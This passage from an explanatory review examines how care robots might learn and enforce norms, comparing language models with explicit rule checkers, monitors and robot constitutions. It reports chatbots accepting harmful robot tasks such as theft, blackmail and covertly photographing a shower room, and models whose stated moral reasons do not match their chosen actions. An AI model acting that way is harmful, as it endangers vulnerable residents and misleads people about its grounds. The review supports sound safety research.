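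This objection has less force for many of the norms a robot needs. People can reasonably disagree about whether euthanasia is permissible, but if a care home has a rule about whether visitors may collect medicines, a robot that gets the rule wrong is mistaken. A community's judgments are also good evidence of what its norms are, because the norms belong to that community. The arguments about hidden grounds and ready-made scenarios still apply to these norms.

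Snoswell and colleagues agree with much of the critics' diagnosis but do not propose explicit norms as the remedy. They think models understand morality considerably better than they behave, and that training could narrow the gap. Checking a piece of reasoning is usually easier than producing it, so a program that reliably recognised good moral reasoning could help train models to produce it. If this worked, developers could improve a robot's reasons without writing down its norms.

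### Newer tests

Several researchers have since designed tests that examine a model's reasons as well as its verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes a test in which models give the moral reasons attached to each feature of a case and then combine them into an overall judgment. It also assesses how models gather information. The test in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses 200 dilemmas without an obvious answer and scores how well the model defends its verdict under questioning. A care home could adapt this method by asking the robot why a visitor may not have the pills, and then whether the same reason applies to a nurse or to the resident's daughter.

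*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports mixed results for 13 newer language models, classified by a scale of moral development that runs from avoiding punishment to acting on general principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages, regardless of their size or how the researchers worded the prompt. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The paper suggests that training taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners, but presents this as an inference from correlations.

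*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more favourable. It concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge and that even some smaller models do well on four abilities involved in moral reasoning when this knowledge is elicited better. The two findings are compatible, because a model can know a lot about morality and still choose an action that its own reasons do not support. This mismatch would be serious in a robot, because the visitor would hear a reason that did not support what the robot was doing.

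These newer tests used written cases rather than robots, so they do not replace the GPT-4 experiment. Neither they nor the study by Wen and colleagues compared a language model with an explicit norm system, although Wen and colleagues developed their scenarios from four test cases that Wen, Zhao Han and Williams had created in 2022 for a program that generated refusals from role-based norms. The result of such a comparison would depend heavily on which rules the explicit system contained. A system with a rule against dispensing the same medicine twice could have given the pharmacist exactly the right reason, but it would have ordered the carrot cake unless someone had also written a norm about friends and food.

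## 2024–2026: Tests of whether a model knows norms and applies them consistently

Norms determine what the speaker wants in many requests to a robot, even when the request contains nothing improper. A nurse who says "pass me a cup" while serving tea means a clean one, but if she is clearing the tables, she probably means a dirty one. She doesn't say which, because anyone who knows the norms about cups can work it out.

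*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from requests of this kind, called Situated Norms in Context (SNIC). Four of the five researchers, including Sarathy and Scheutz, work at Tufts, so the test comes from the critics' own laboratory.

### Choosing the right mug

Each scene has a place, a task, several objects and a request that could refer to more than one of them. In one scene, a person cooking says "hand me the spatula". There is a dirty spatula on the counter, another in the sink, and a clean one that belongs to the speaker. Under the norm of cooking with clean tools, the request refers to the clean one.

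The test covers seven norms and two conflicts between them. The norms concern serving and cooking with clean things, cleaning dirty ones, leaving decorative items alone, not cleaning what somebody is using, and dealing with hazards such as a broken plate. In one conflict, a robot tidying up should remove a hazard before it picks up dirty items.

The researchers wrote 120 scenes and recruited 210 people online. Each person read six scenes, ticked the object or objects they thought the speaker meant, and explained the choice. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most.

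A program then generated 9,000 variants of these scenes, 1,000 for each norm or conflict. It changed the objects and places but kept the properties that matter, such as whether an object is clean or dirty. In one variant, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug". Taylor is standing next to a calculator, a pen, a notebook, one clean mug and two dirty ones.

Twelve language models had to choose the object under three conditions. They received either the description alone, the description with a logical encoding, or both of these with a list of the norms. The encoding restated the scene as separate facts, such as property(obj2, clean) and property(obj2, mug), so that each of several identical mugs had its own label. These are some of the results:

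| Model | Description only | Encoding added | Encoding and norms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 41.5% | 46.6% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Mean of all twelve models | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

The means in the last row are calculated from the twelve published scores. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the first two, 44.2% and 44.1%. For comparison, someone who understood Jordan's request but picked one of the three mugs at random would be right a third of the time.

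### What the list of norms changed

Without the list, even GPT-4.1 chose the wrong object in about two out of five scenes, although the norms were ordinary ones, such as cooking with a clean spoon. Abrams and colleagues suspect that such norms are hard to learn from text because people seldom need to write down rules as obvious as not using a stranger's toothbrush.

With the list, GPT-4.1 made only four mistakes per thousand scenes. The list contained all the norms in the test, so the model still had to find the one that applied. Its main difficulty had evidently been thinking of the norm unprompted. An explicit norm system also needs somebody to state its norms, so on this point the result is better evidence for written norms than for any particular program for applying them. It also supports having a care home's manager write the norms into the model's prompt.

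However, the researchers used the same norms to decide which answers were correct, so a model given the list also had the grading criteria. A care home's list would be far longer and contain exceptions. The test does not show whether GPT-4.1 would still find the right norm among several hundred.

Adding the logical encoding, which restated facts already in the description, lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 22 percentage points and raised that of Granite, the smallest model, by 19. GPT-4.1's score changed by less than three points. These results bear on the argument from stability because they show that sensitivity to how a scene is presented was a much bigger problem for some small models than for the strongest one.

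Models that did well at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to do badly when they had to prioritise a hazard over dirty items. Abrams and colleagues take this as a sign that models favour tidiness even where safety should come first. The correlation is weak evidence, though, because it is based on only twelve models.

### How far people agreed on the answers

The scoring allows only one right answer per scene, but people often disagreed about it. Of all 460 responses to the 51 scenes, 50% named only the expected object, 34% named it along with others, and 16% left it out. The share that named only the expected object ranged from 31% for a conflict about tidying a library to 65% for the norm against cleaning things in use.

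The researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It was at most 0.22, and below zero for five of the nine norms and conflicts. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most people give the same answer, as they did here if one counts every response that included the expected object, but the answers were still not unanimous.

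These figures cover only the scenes that passed the selection. In the other 69, more than half of the original set, the object the researchers expected was not people's most common choice, even though the researchers specialize in norms. A language model that chose a different object in one of those scenes might still have understood the speaker. GPT-4.1's 57% is not directly comparable with the 50% for people, because people judged different versions of the scenes and could tick several objects, but people clearly did not score perfectly either.

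The 9,000 variants also provide less evidence than their number suggests. All 1,000 variants about decorative items come from two scenes and 17 responses, and the researchers did not ask people to judge the variants. They also tested eleven of the models on the 51 original scenes, providing only the description. The models averaged 53% on these scenes, compared with 44% on the variants. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the variants are harder, but the mix of norms also differs. Almost a third of the original scenes concern serving with clean items, compared with a ninth of the variants.

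Ten of the twelve models were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and ran in a compressed form. A real robot could ask "which mug?", but the researchers did not let the models ask questions because they wanted to see how much a model could infer from the context alone.

### Estimating what people find appropriate

Language models have done much better when researchers ask them how people judge a particular action. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues put models in the place of participants in three earlier studies. GPT-4's ratings of what a robot should say after a mishap, such as knocking a box off a table, correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.82 on average). So did its ratings of how desirable, intentional and surprising various actions were (0.83).

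But no model came close to reproducing the differences in how people judge the same action by a human and by a robot. Because of these differences, a care home cannot assume that its norms for nurses also suit a robot. GPT-4 also did worse with frames from the original videos than with written descriptions, partly because it misdescribed more than half of the scenes.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, with 555 everyday scenarios that combine 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Several models estimated the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 people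 whose ratings made up the averages. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 98% of those people.

That comparison was unfair to the people, because they gave their own opinions rather than estimating the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may still know that most people do. A follow-up by the same team, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), asked 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme estimates, as if every action were simply right or wrong.

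The models made similar mistakes. In the 2025 study, for example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service.

Averaging the estimates of several models does little to remove mistakes that they share. If every model has a typical error of s, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n models has this typical error:

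s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The correlations between the four models in the 2025 study averaged about 0.49. Averaging four such models would reduce the typical error to 79% of a single model's, and averaging more could not bring it below 70%. If people's errors were independent, averaging four people would halve their typical error, and larger groups would reduce it further.

The 2026 study found that averaging models' estimates helped little, while averaging people's estimates helped a great deal. The most accurate estimates came from what the paper calls hybrids, which combine estimates from models and people but contain no explicit norms. A care home that used a second language model to check the first would therefore often miss mistakes that both models make. A nurse would probably be a better check, even if she made more mistakes, because her mistakes would be different.

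### Why a model can know a norm and fail to apply it

A model can do well at estimating norms and badly at SNIC because the tasks require different abilities. A rating question gives the model the behaviour and the situation, so it only has to judge how acceptable they are together, and an estimate half a point off does no harm. The request "Pass me a cup" doesn't mention cleanliness. To hand the nurse the right cup, the model has to realise that a norm about clean cups is relevant, work out what it requires during this task, compare it with the state of each cup, and choose one.

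A model might therefore estimate correctly that people strongly disapprove of serving tea in a dirty cup, and still hand the nurse a dirty cup. It could also follow a norm it was told, even if it would have misjudged that norm's strength. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner keeps the strength of a norm separate from its application, so a designer can test and correct either without changing the other.

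But the studies tested different sets of models. The best results on the 555 scenarios came from large models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while most of the models in SNIC were small. Some of the gap between knowing norms and applying them may therefore come from differences in how capable the models were.

Norms also include expectations about how people respond when someone breaks them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models anticipate these responses. Most of the commercial models judged the appropriateness of behaviour much as people did, but the paper reports that models underestimate how often real communities respond to a violation with support and attempts to repair the damage. Malle and colleagues wanted robots to infer normative demand partly from people's reactions to violations. A robot that relied on a model's expectations instead might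 treat a forgotten greeting as more serious than the people around it do.

### Norms in ninety societies

The 555 scenarios measure only average American opinion. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate the average rating in each society.

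All four understated the differences between societies. On average, their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey results did. They were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33 when averaged over scenarios.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary activities such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, the result partly supports Scheutz's complaint that norms are not written down, because models would learn less about norms that people follow without discussing them in print.

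Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. For example, the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, but none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. A developer who doesn't specify where the robot works may therefore get roughly the model's estimate of American norms.

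The survey's participants were volunteers, about 70% of them students, and were not representative of their countries. However, GPT-5 was hardly any better at identifying the cultural differences when the researchers asked it specifically about students.

These models could not reliably provide an accurate national estimate, and even an accurate one would only be a starting point for a robot in an Algiers care home.

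### Drawing conclusions from a norm

A robot that has the right norm must also draw the right conclusions from it. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on short inferences about obligation and permission. In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. A robot that rejected this inference might conclude that it must lock the medicine cabinet but may not do so.

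Four of the five models did poorly on this inference but tended to accept the equivalent one, that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory, so their answers were logically inconsistent. The wording explains at least some of the failures. One problem asked whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it does not, because "can choose to" suggests one is free not to. Many English speakers would agree, and Ozeki and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to such phrases.

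The models also tended to accept that "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". By the same reasoning, a duty to give the pills to a nurse implies a duty to give them to a nurse or a visitor. The original duty would still stand, but a robot that acted only on the weaker one could wrongly give the pills to the visitor. The benchmark counts this inference as a mistake because it conflicts with ordinary intuition, but standard deontic logic permits it, so an explicit system built on that logic would draw the same conclusion.

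Common sense also interfered with GPT-4o's logical reasoning. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 94% of the problems correctly when their content agreed with common sense, but 72% when it did not. It scored 87% on problems with made-up words, where common sense could neither help nor mislead it. An automated logic program would apply its rules the same way to all three kinds, which is an advantage for a care home with an unusual rule if somebody has translated the rule correctly. Worked examples raised GPT-4o's overall score from 84% to 97%, so prompting can make up much of the difference.

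### Harmful commands

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested four chatbots on 31 harmful tasks for a robot, including theft, blackmail and sabotage. Each chatbot filled in a table, marking every task as acceptable or unacceptable and rating its difficulty. The warning from King's College London about discrimination came from this study, which a journal published in 2025.

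Every chatbot accepted at least one harmful task. HuggingChat, which ran on Llama 2, accepted ten, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Google's Gemini accepted three, and Microsoft's Copilot, which used GPT-4, accepted one. All four accepted moving people's mobility aids into a corner, possibly because the task resembles tidying up. The prompt did not say that the owners had agreed, and without a wheelchair or walking frame a person may be unable to leave the room.

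Some verdicts depended on how the task was worded. All four chatbots rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. These two had the norm in some sense, but did not recognise a plain description of its violation. A robot's instructions are much more likely to resemble the description than the label, since people with bad intentions seldom state them.

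In another part of the study, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of at least 80% that a "Gypsy" person's office would be dirty, but it did not make this prediction for a "Romani" person. Both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. This is direct evidence for the argument from stability.

Azeem and colleagues treat a single failure as proof that a system is unsafe for general use, much as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in its first tests. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to deploy a robot among vulnerable people. However, it does not measure how often a system fails, and the researchers ran each prompt only once in each condition. They also counted a chatbot as failing if it called a harmful task feasible. This is a weaker test of norms, because stealing a wallet may well be feasible for a robot that would never do it.

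In a second condition, the researchers asked only about difficulty, not acceptability, and the chatbots stopped fewer of the harmful tasks. Asking the normative question explicitly helped, as the list of norms did in SNIC. A developer could make a program ask that question before every action, but this would not be enough, because the chatbots accepted some harmful tasks even when asked.

### Newer models

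The harmful-command test used chatbots from December 2023, and the strongest model in SNIC was GPT-4.1, from 2025. None of the experiments tested a model from the second half of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would choose the wrong mug or accept a harmful command. Newer models would probably do considerably better on both.

It is less clear that models are getting better at judging cultural differences. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than the older GPT-5 at estimating how much societies differ and at telling which are stricter, although the two models ran with different reasoning settings. Abrams and colleagues have published SNIC's scenes and code, so developers can run the test on any new model before putting it in a robot.

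## 2023–2026: Models that propose norms and explicit systems that enforce them

The main reply to the critics is to divide the work between a language model and a conventional program. The language model, which has wide coverage, suggests norms and interprets requests. The program stores the approved norms and checks the robot's plans against them. The Tufts laboratory has itself moved towards this arrangement, and several independent groups have built parts of it.

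### Where the model sits and what stays guaranteed

Sarathy and colleagues connect their four depths of integration to the formal guarantees that a robot keeps at each one:

| Level | What the model does | What happens to the guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Rewords free speech into simple English for the existing parser | The architecture keeps any guarantees it had |
| Component | Replaces one part, such as the parser or the planner | Guarantees about how the robot interprets instructions may weaken |
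| Language system | Replaces all the language processing | The robot generally loses guarantees of deterministic behaviour, such as making the same plan in the same context |
| End to end | Replaces everything between the sensors and the motors | The robot loses any guarantees of performance |

Even when the model serves only as a translator, the guarantees cover only what happens after the translation. If the model turns "don't give her the tablets" into "give her the tablets", DIARC's guarantees will apply to the mistranslated sentence. An end-to-end robot also lacks a symbolic plan for a norm checker to examine, whereas robots in the other arrangements still produce goals or actions in a notation that a program can compare with a stored norm.

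To compare the translator with a model that replaces the parser, the team built 300 simple sentences, such as "put the mug left of the banana", from templates. They ran these through DIARC's own parser to get the correct answers. GPT-4 then reworded the sentences to make them more polite or casual, or to add hesitations, self-corrections and speech-recognition errors. This produced more than 22,000 training examples and two test sets of 2,000 sentences each.

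One measure was variable binding, which means attaching each description to the right thing. For "put the red cup on the table", the output must attach "red" and "cup" to the object the robot moves and "table" to the place where it puts it. In a care home, a binding mistake could swap the person who owns a bottle with the person who should receive it. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a list of the robot's actions and properties in the prompt, the model used as a parser bound the variables correctly in 94% of sentences, and the translator did so in 70%. With unfamiliar actions and properties, the parser was correct in 3% of sentences and the translator in 0%.

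This is an awkward result for the explicit side, because the arrangement that keeps all the guarantees understood people less well. The weak point was the symbolic parser, which accepted only 74% of the reworded sentences. On the most natural reading of the published scores, about 95% of the sentences it accepted had correct bindings. (The paper's text treats the scores as shares of the accepted sentences only, but they follow the acceptance rate so closely in every condition that they look like shares of all sentences.)

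On that reading, the two arrangements also fail differently. When the symbolic parser rejects a sentence, the robot can tell the speaker that it did not understand. Undetected binding mistakes affected about 4% of all sentences with the translator and about 6% with the model as parser. The difference was greater with unfamiliar actions: the model as parser always produced well-formed output but usually named the wrong action, while the symbolic parser rejected 65% of the translator's sentences and got the action wrong in the rest. In a care home, a rejected request wastes somebody's time, but a well-formed command for the wrong action could lead the robot to move the wrong bottle. Still, few people would tolerate a robot that failed to understand a quarter of what they said.

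The models were small as well as old. The team left out GPT-4 because it was far too slow in preliminary tests for conversation with a robot. The experiment does not show how well either arrangement would translate a norm, since the sentences were commands and simple statements of fact. It also gives no reason to abandon explicit norms, because the model used as a parser still produced symbolic statements that a norm checker could examine before the robot moved.

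### Letting a model suggest the norms

*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) describes how a robot might get norms from a model while it works. (An MAS is a multi-agent system, in which several programs, robots or people interact.) In the paper's example, a robot is looking after a child under three who asks for large scissors to cut up paper. The robot has general norms but none about scissors, so it queries a model trained on childcare scenarios to check whether fetching them would break a norm, and the model identifies two violations.

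The robot then queries the model for an alternative that would still let the child cut the paper. The model outputs safety scissors, provided the child's mother agrees. The robot tells the child, and its planner must arrange to ask the mother before fetching the scissors. The robot also stores the specific norms it has learned so it can handle a similar request from memory.

Storing the norms would make the robot faster and more consistent, since rewording the prompt or updating the model could not change a norm already in memory. But nobody reviews the norms before the robot stores them, so if the model's first answer was wrong, the robot would make the same mistake every time. Savarimuthu and colleagues present the scenario as a vision for future systems and did not build the robot.

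A robot could also infer norms from the people around it, but recent models do this badly. In *Reading the Room*, Liu and Nalisnick (2026) put language-model agents in debates where norms controlled who could join in. The norms were invented, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents copied harmless quirks along with the rules that the group enforced, even when the experiment penalised unnecessary imitation. A care-home robot might conclude that nurses must carry pills in their left hand because the nurse it watches always does. A person reviewing the robot's proposed norms would probably delete that one immediately.

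*EvoPlan* (2026) derives its norms from unlabelled records of earlier robot operations. They include rules such as stopping at red lights and preferences such as keeping a distance from people. A language model proposes plans for a new task, and formal validators send them back for repair until one passes. If a constraint fails while the robot is working, the robot keeps the steps it has completed and replans the rest.

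The validators can check that a plan satisfies its formal constraints, but not that those constraints are the community's norms. The records contain no labelled violations and, as Malle and colleagues had pointed out, observed behaviour reveals little about prohibitions. Drawing norms from records could save a designer a lot of writing, but someone would still have to check the resulting norms.

### Turning stated norms into checks

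*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on enforcement. In its system, a person states constraints in English, GPT-4 translates each one into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. A program then combines the formulas into an automaton that tracks what the robot has done. A language model plans the task one step at a time. If its next step would break a constraint, the program blocks the step and a model explains why. The planner gets this explanation in its prompt and tries again.

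In one example, the robot has to put a book on a shelf but must turn on the coffee machine before it picks up the book. The planner tries to pick up the book first. The program blocks this, and the planner's next attempt starts by going to the coffee machine.

The researchers tested the system on simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. These are the shares of runs in which the robot broke no constraint:

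| Arrangement | Moving between rooms | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the constraints | 38% | 30% |
| Constraints in the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Constraints in the prompt, more precisely worded by experts | 54% | 62% |
| Automatic check, unverified formulas | 84% | 94% |
| Automatic check, formulas verified by experts | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, because the program blocks every step that would break a verified formula and the simulator told it the true state of every object. The robot's 98% task completion rate under these restrictions is more informative. The scores for unverified formulas are also useful because they show the effect of mistranslation, which lowered safety by up to 16 percentage points and reduced task success to 76% and 88%.

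Yang and colleagues then gave a four-legged Spot robot up to ten constraints per task. When the constraints were only in the prompt, the robot obeyed them all in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five constraints. With the automatic check it obeyed them in every run, although the researchers assumed that the formulas were correct and gave the robot access to the state of each object. The planner was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models are much better at following lists of instructions. Abrams and colleagues found that giving GPT-4.1 a list of norms raised its score to nearly perfect. The automatic check should therefore offer a smaller advantage today, particularly when the list is short.

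The published examples also show how easily a translation can go wrong. Temporal logic has two versions of "until". Under the weak version, a robot can satisfy "no pills until a nurse agrees" by never handing over any pills. The strong version also requires that a nurse eventually agrees, which turns a ban into a duty to obtain agreement. Yang and colleagues use the strong version for "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", but the weak version for similar sentences elsewhere.

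One of the example translations in the GPT-4 prompt appears to reverse the order of events. It translates "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" into a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B. If the specialists who wrote the prompt can overlook this, a nurse is very unlikely to notice a similar mistake in the formula for the medicines norm.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes a system that combines a separate, trusted language model, rules written in temporal logic, and a program that constructs a robot plan satisfying those rules.

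### Checking the rules against one another

A correctly translated norm can still be a bad one, or conflict with another norm. The most complete treatment of this problem comes from outside the Tufts circle. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for deriving rules from general principles, checking them, building them into a robot and verifying the result. Its example is a prototype home-care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency.

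Two of its rules concern emergencies. The robot must call for support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding the person on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for several minutes. Both rules look reasonable, and the second respects the person's autonomy.

One automatic check found that the rules can conflict. If the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then sounds, one rule requires a call that the other forbids. The researchers suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to respond to the alarm. This also weakens the protection of the person's wishes, because the rule no longer forbids the call after that minute.

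A second check showed that the robot could never call for support for an unconscious person on the floor, because a rule banned calling without the person's agreement. Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

Formal rules have the substantial advantage that this kind of fault can be found before anyone gets hurt. But the check found this one only because somebody had specified that the robot must be able to get help for a fallen person. The check for missing rules compares the rules with a list of things that must never happen, and people have to write that list too. Calinescu and colleagues therefore consider it an open problem to determine when a set of rules is sufficient. They quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody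 can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances.

Their paper also illustrates how a condition can disappear when someone restates a rule. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The paper later describes the safeguard that enforces this rule as preventing the call unless the person agrees, with an exception for smoke alarms. If an engineer built the safeguard from that description, an unconscious person would again get no help.

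Rules written by people need checking as much as rules suggested by a model. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), eight specialists from law, medicine, ethics, engineering and other fields wrote 233 rules in a formal notation. The researchers found 40 problems in them, about one for every six rules. The specialists also found the work difficult and slow.

A language model can make the checker's output easier to use. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a program that gives a model the rules, a description of the robot and the sequence of events that exposed a conflict. The model explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests changes. The formal checker can test whether a change removes the conflict, so a bad suggestion does little harm as long as a person also judges whether the new rule is sensible.

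### Supervising a model through DIARC

In *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols* (2026), Scheutz and Krause described how an outside model could control a robot under DIARC's supervision. They made DIARC's actions available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets language models call other programs.

If a user asks for the blue bottle, the model first calls a tool that searches the robot's surroundings and returns an identifier such as "physobj_7". It then calls another tool to pick up the bottle. This second call becomes a DIARC goal, so the architecture checks that the bottle is visible and within reach before the robot moves. If something has hidden the bottle, the architecture reports this to the model, which can search again or ask the user for help.

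These conditions are physical, so a pill bottle can satisfy them as easily as a bottle of water. DIARC can check norms separately in TRADE, the software layer that connects its components, before and after every call from one component to another. In Scheutz and Krause's example, a planning agent requests that a robot deliver a package, but the robot's route passes through a restricted corridor. A monitoring program blocks the delivery and identifies the constraint that the route would break. The planning agent then requests another route, the monitor approves it, and the log records both attempts.

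A care home could attach the medicines norm to every call that moves an object. The system would then enforce the norm even if the model's prompt didn't include it or the model's output conflicted with it. This is a considerable advantage over relying on a norm in the prompt, which the model might fail to apply.

The evidence for the system is still limited. The researchers connected the search and pick-up tools to a model with 8 billion parameters. They report that the model used the tools correctly and that DIARC caught the calls the robot could not carry out, but they give no success rates. The delivery is an illustration rather than an experiment. People currently have to program each check by hand. Scheutz and Krause propose measuring what share of unsafe requests the monitor blocks and how often the robot can replan afterwards, but have not yet done so.

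Researchers outside Tufts who use another architecture, Soar, have proposed a similar design, with a conventional program in charge of the language model. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, propose a kitchen robot whose central program compares the model's answers with its own stored knowledge and can ask a person to confirm them. They tested ChatGPT on parts of the language problem but had not yet built the complete system.

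### Robot constitutions

An alternative is to write the norms down but let a model apply them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older systems of interacting programs, whose norms were formal and could be verified, with language-model agents, which follow written principles by judging their own actions against them. The most detailed example for robots is Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which calls a set of such rules a constitution. A developer places the constitution at the start of the model's prompt.

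The researchers had models write most of their constitutions. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices from earlier robotics work and had an image generator add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then described situations that could arise in each scene and wrote rules to prevent harm. Another process merged the rules while trying to avoid duplicates and conflicts. In some cases, a model also looked for situations where a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to handle them.

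This process could give a robot rules about many situations that no designer would think of. It can also produce strange rules, such as one that barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review every constitution before using it and adapt it to the place where the robot works. They note that a healthcare facility might want the door-handle rule.

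To test the constitutions, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether various instructions would violate them and compared its answers with people's judgments of which instructions were undesirable. The best constitution averaged 84.3% agreement across two conditions, with 87.7% under an ordinary prompt and 80.9% under a prompt that told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. With an ordinary prompt and no constitution, the model agreed with people 83.6% of the time, although it was asked a slightly different question.

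Under ordinary instructions, the best constitution added only about four percentage points. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" reached 86.3%, and the researchers suggest that such short constitutions may do well mainly because the model's own judgment is good. That supports using models for coverage but makes it hard to tell how much the written rules contribute. The long constitutions had a much clearer advantage in the reversed condition, where the model had to rely on the text.

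The best constitution had about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, but one with about 12,500 characters did nearly as well, at 82.3%. A care-home manager could read and change any single rule in the longer one but would struggle to understand the whole. Sermanet and colleagues leave a fuller search for conflicts between the rules to future work, while Calinescu and colleagues already have programs that check formal rules for such conflicts.

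The researchers also connected the model to live video and found mistakes in how it applied the rules. It objected to cutting a banana because it considered the banana fragile, and to cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. The researchers regard the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree. In both cases, the model named the rule, so a person could see what went wrong. A formal system would avoid the banana mistake only if its stored facts did not list bananas as fragile. If it asked a model which objects were fragile, it could make the same mistake.

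A model may also fail to use a norm it has. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether models follow unstated norms while they plan everyday tasks from images. Descriptions of the relevant parts of the scene helped Gemini 3 Pro more than general norms retrieved from a store did. A written constitution is therefore of limited use to a robot that doesn't notice the wet floor or sleeping resident a rule applies to.

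Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would compare each command with the constitution before the robot carried it out, but they have not built the complete system. The safety brain would have much the same position as Scheutz and Krause's monitor, but a language model would do the checking, so the same rule and facts might not always produce the same verdict.

### The pill-bottle request in a hybrid

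The parts described above can be combined to handle the care-home request. If everything works, the process is as follows:

1. Proposal: the manager describes the home, and a model drafts norms for the robot, including "Give medicines only to nursing staff."
2. Review: a nurse corrects the draft and approves it.
3. Formal statement: the model translates the norm into temporal logic, and an engineer checks it. The result is G((handOver(x, y) ∧ medicine(x)) → nurse(y)). In words, whenever the robot hands an item x to a person y and x is a medicine, y must be a nurse.
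4. Grounding: a visitor asks for "Mum's tablets". The robot links the words to object 7, which it classifies as a medicine. It identifies the visitor as person 3, who is not on the nursing staff.
5. Check: the planner proposes handOver(object7, person3), and the monitor blocks it because it would make the formula false.
6. Refusal: the program takes its reason from the formula. The robot says that it may give medicines only to nursing staff and offers to fetch a nurse.
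7. Record: the log keeps the request, the blocked action, the norm and the facts that the robot used.

Each of these steps can go wrong:

| Step | Example of an error | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The draft omits the home's rule about food for residents who have trouble swallowing | Probably not, because the nurse is reading the rules that are there |
| Review | The nurse forgets that one resident keeps her own inhaler | Yes, when the robot refuses to pass it to her |
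| Formal statement | The translation swaps two conditions, so the robot may give nurses only medicines and may give visitors anything | The engineer might, and a test with a visitor and a pill bottle would reveal it |
| Grounding | The robot mistakes a visitor in a blue tunic for a nurse | Not at the time, because the action passes the check |
| Check | The robot puts the bottle on a table beside the visitor, which does not count as handing it over | Not the monitor, which is looking for a different action |
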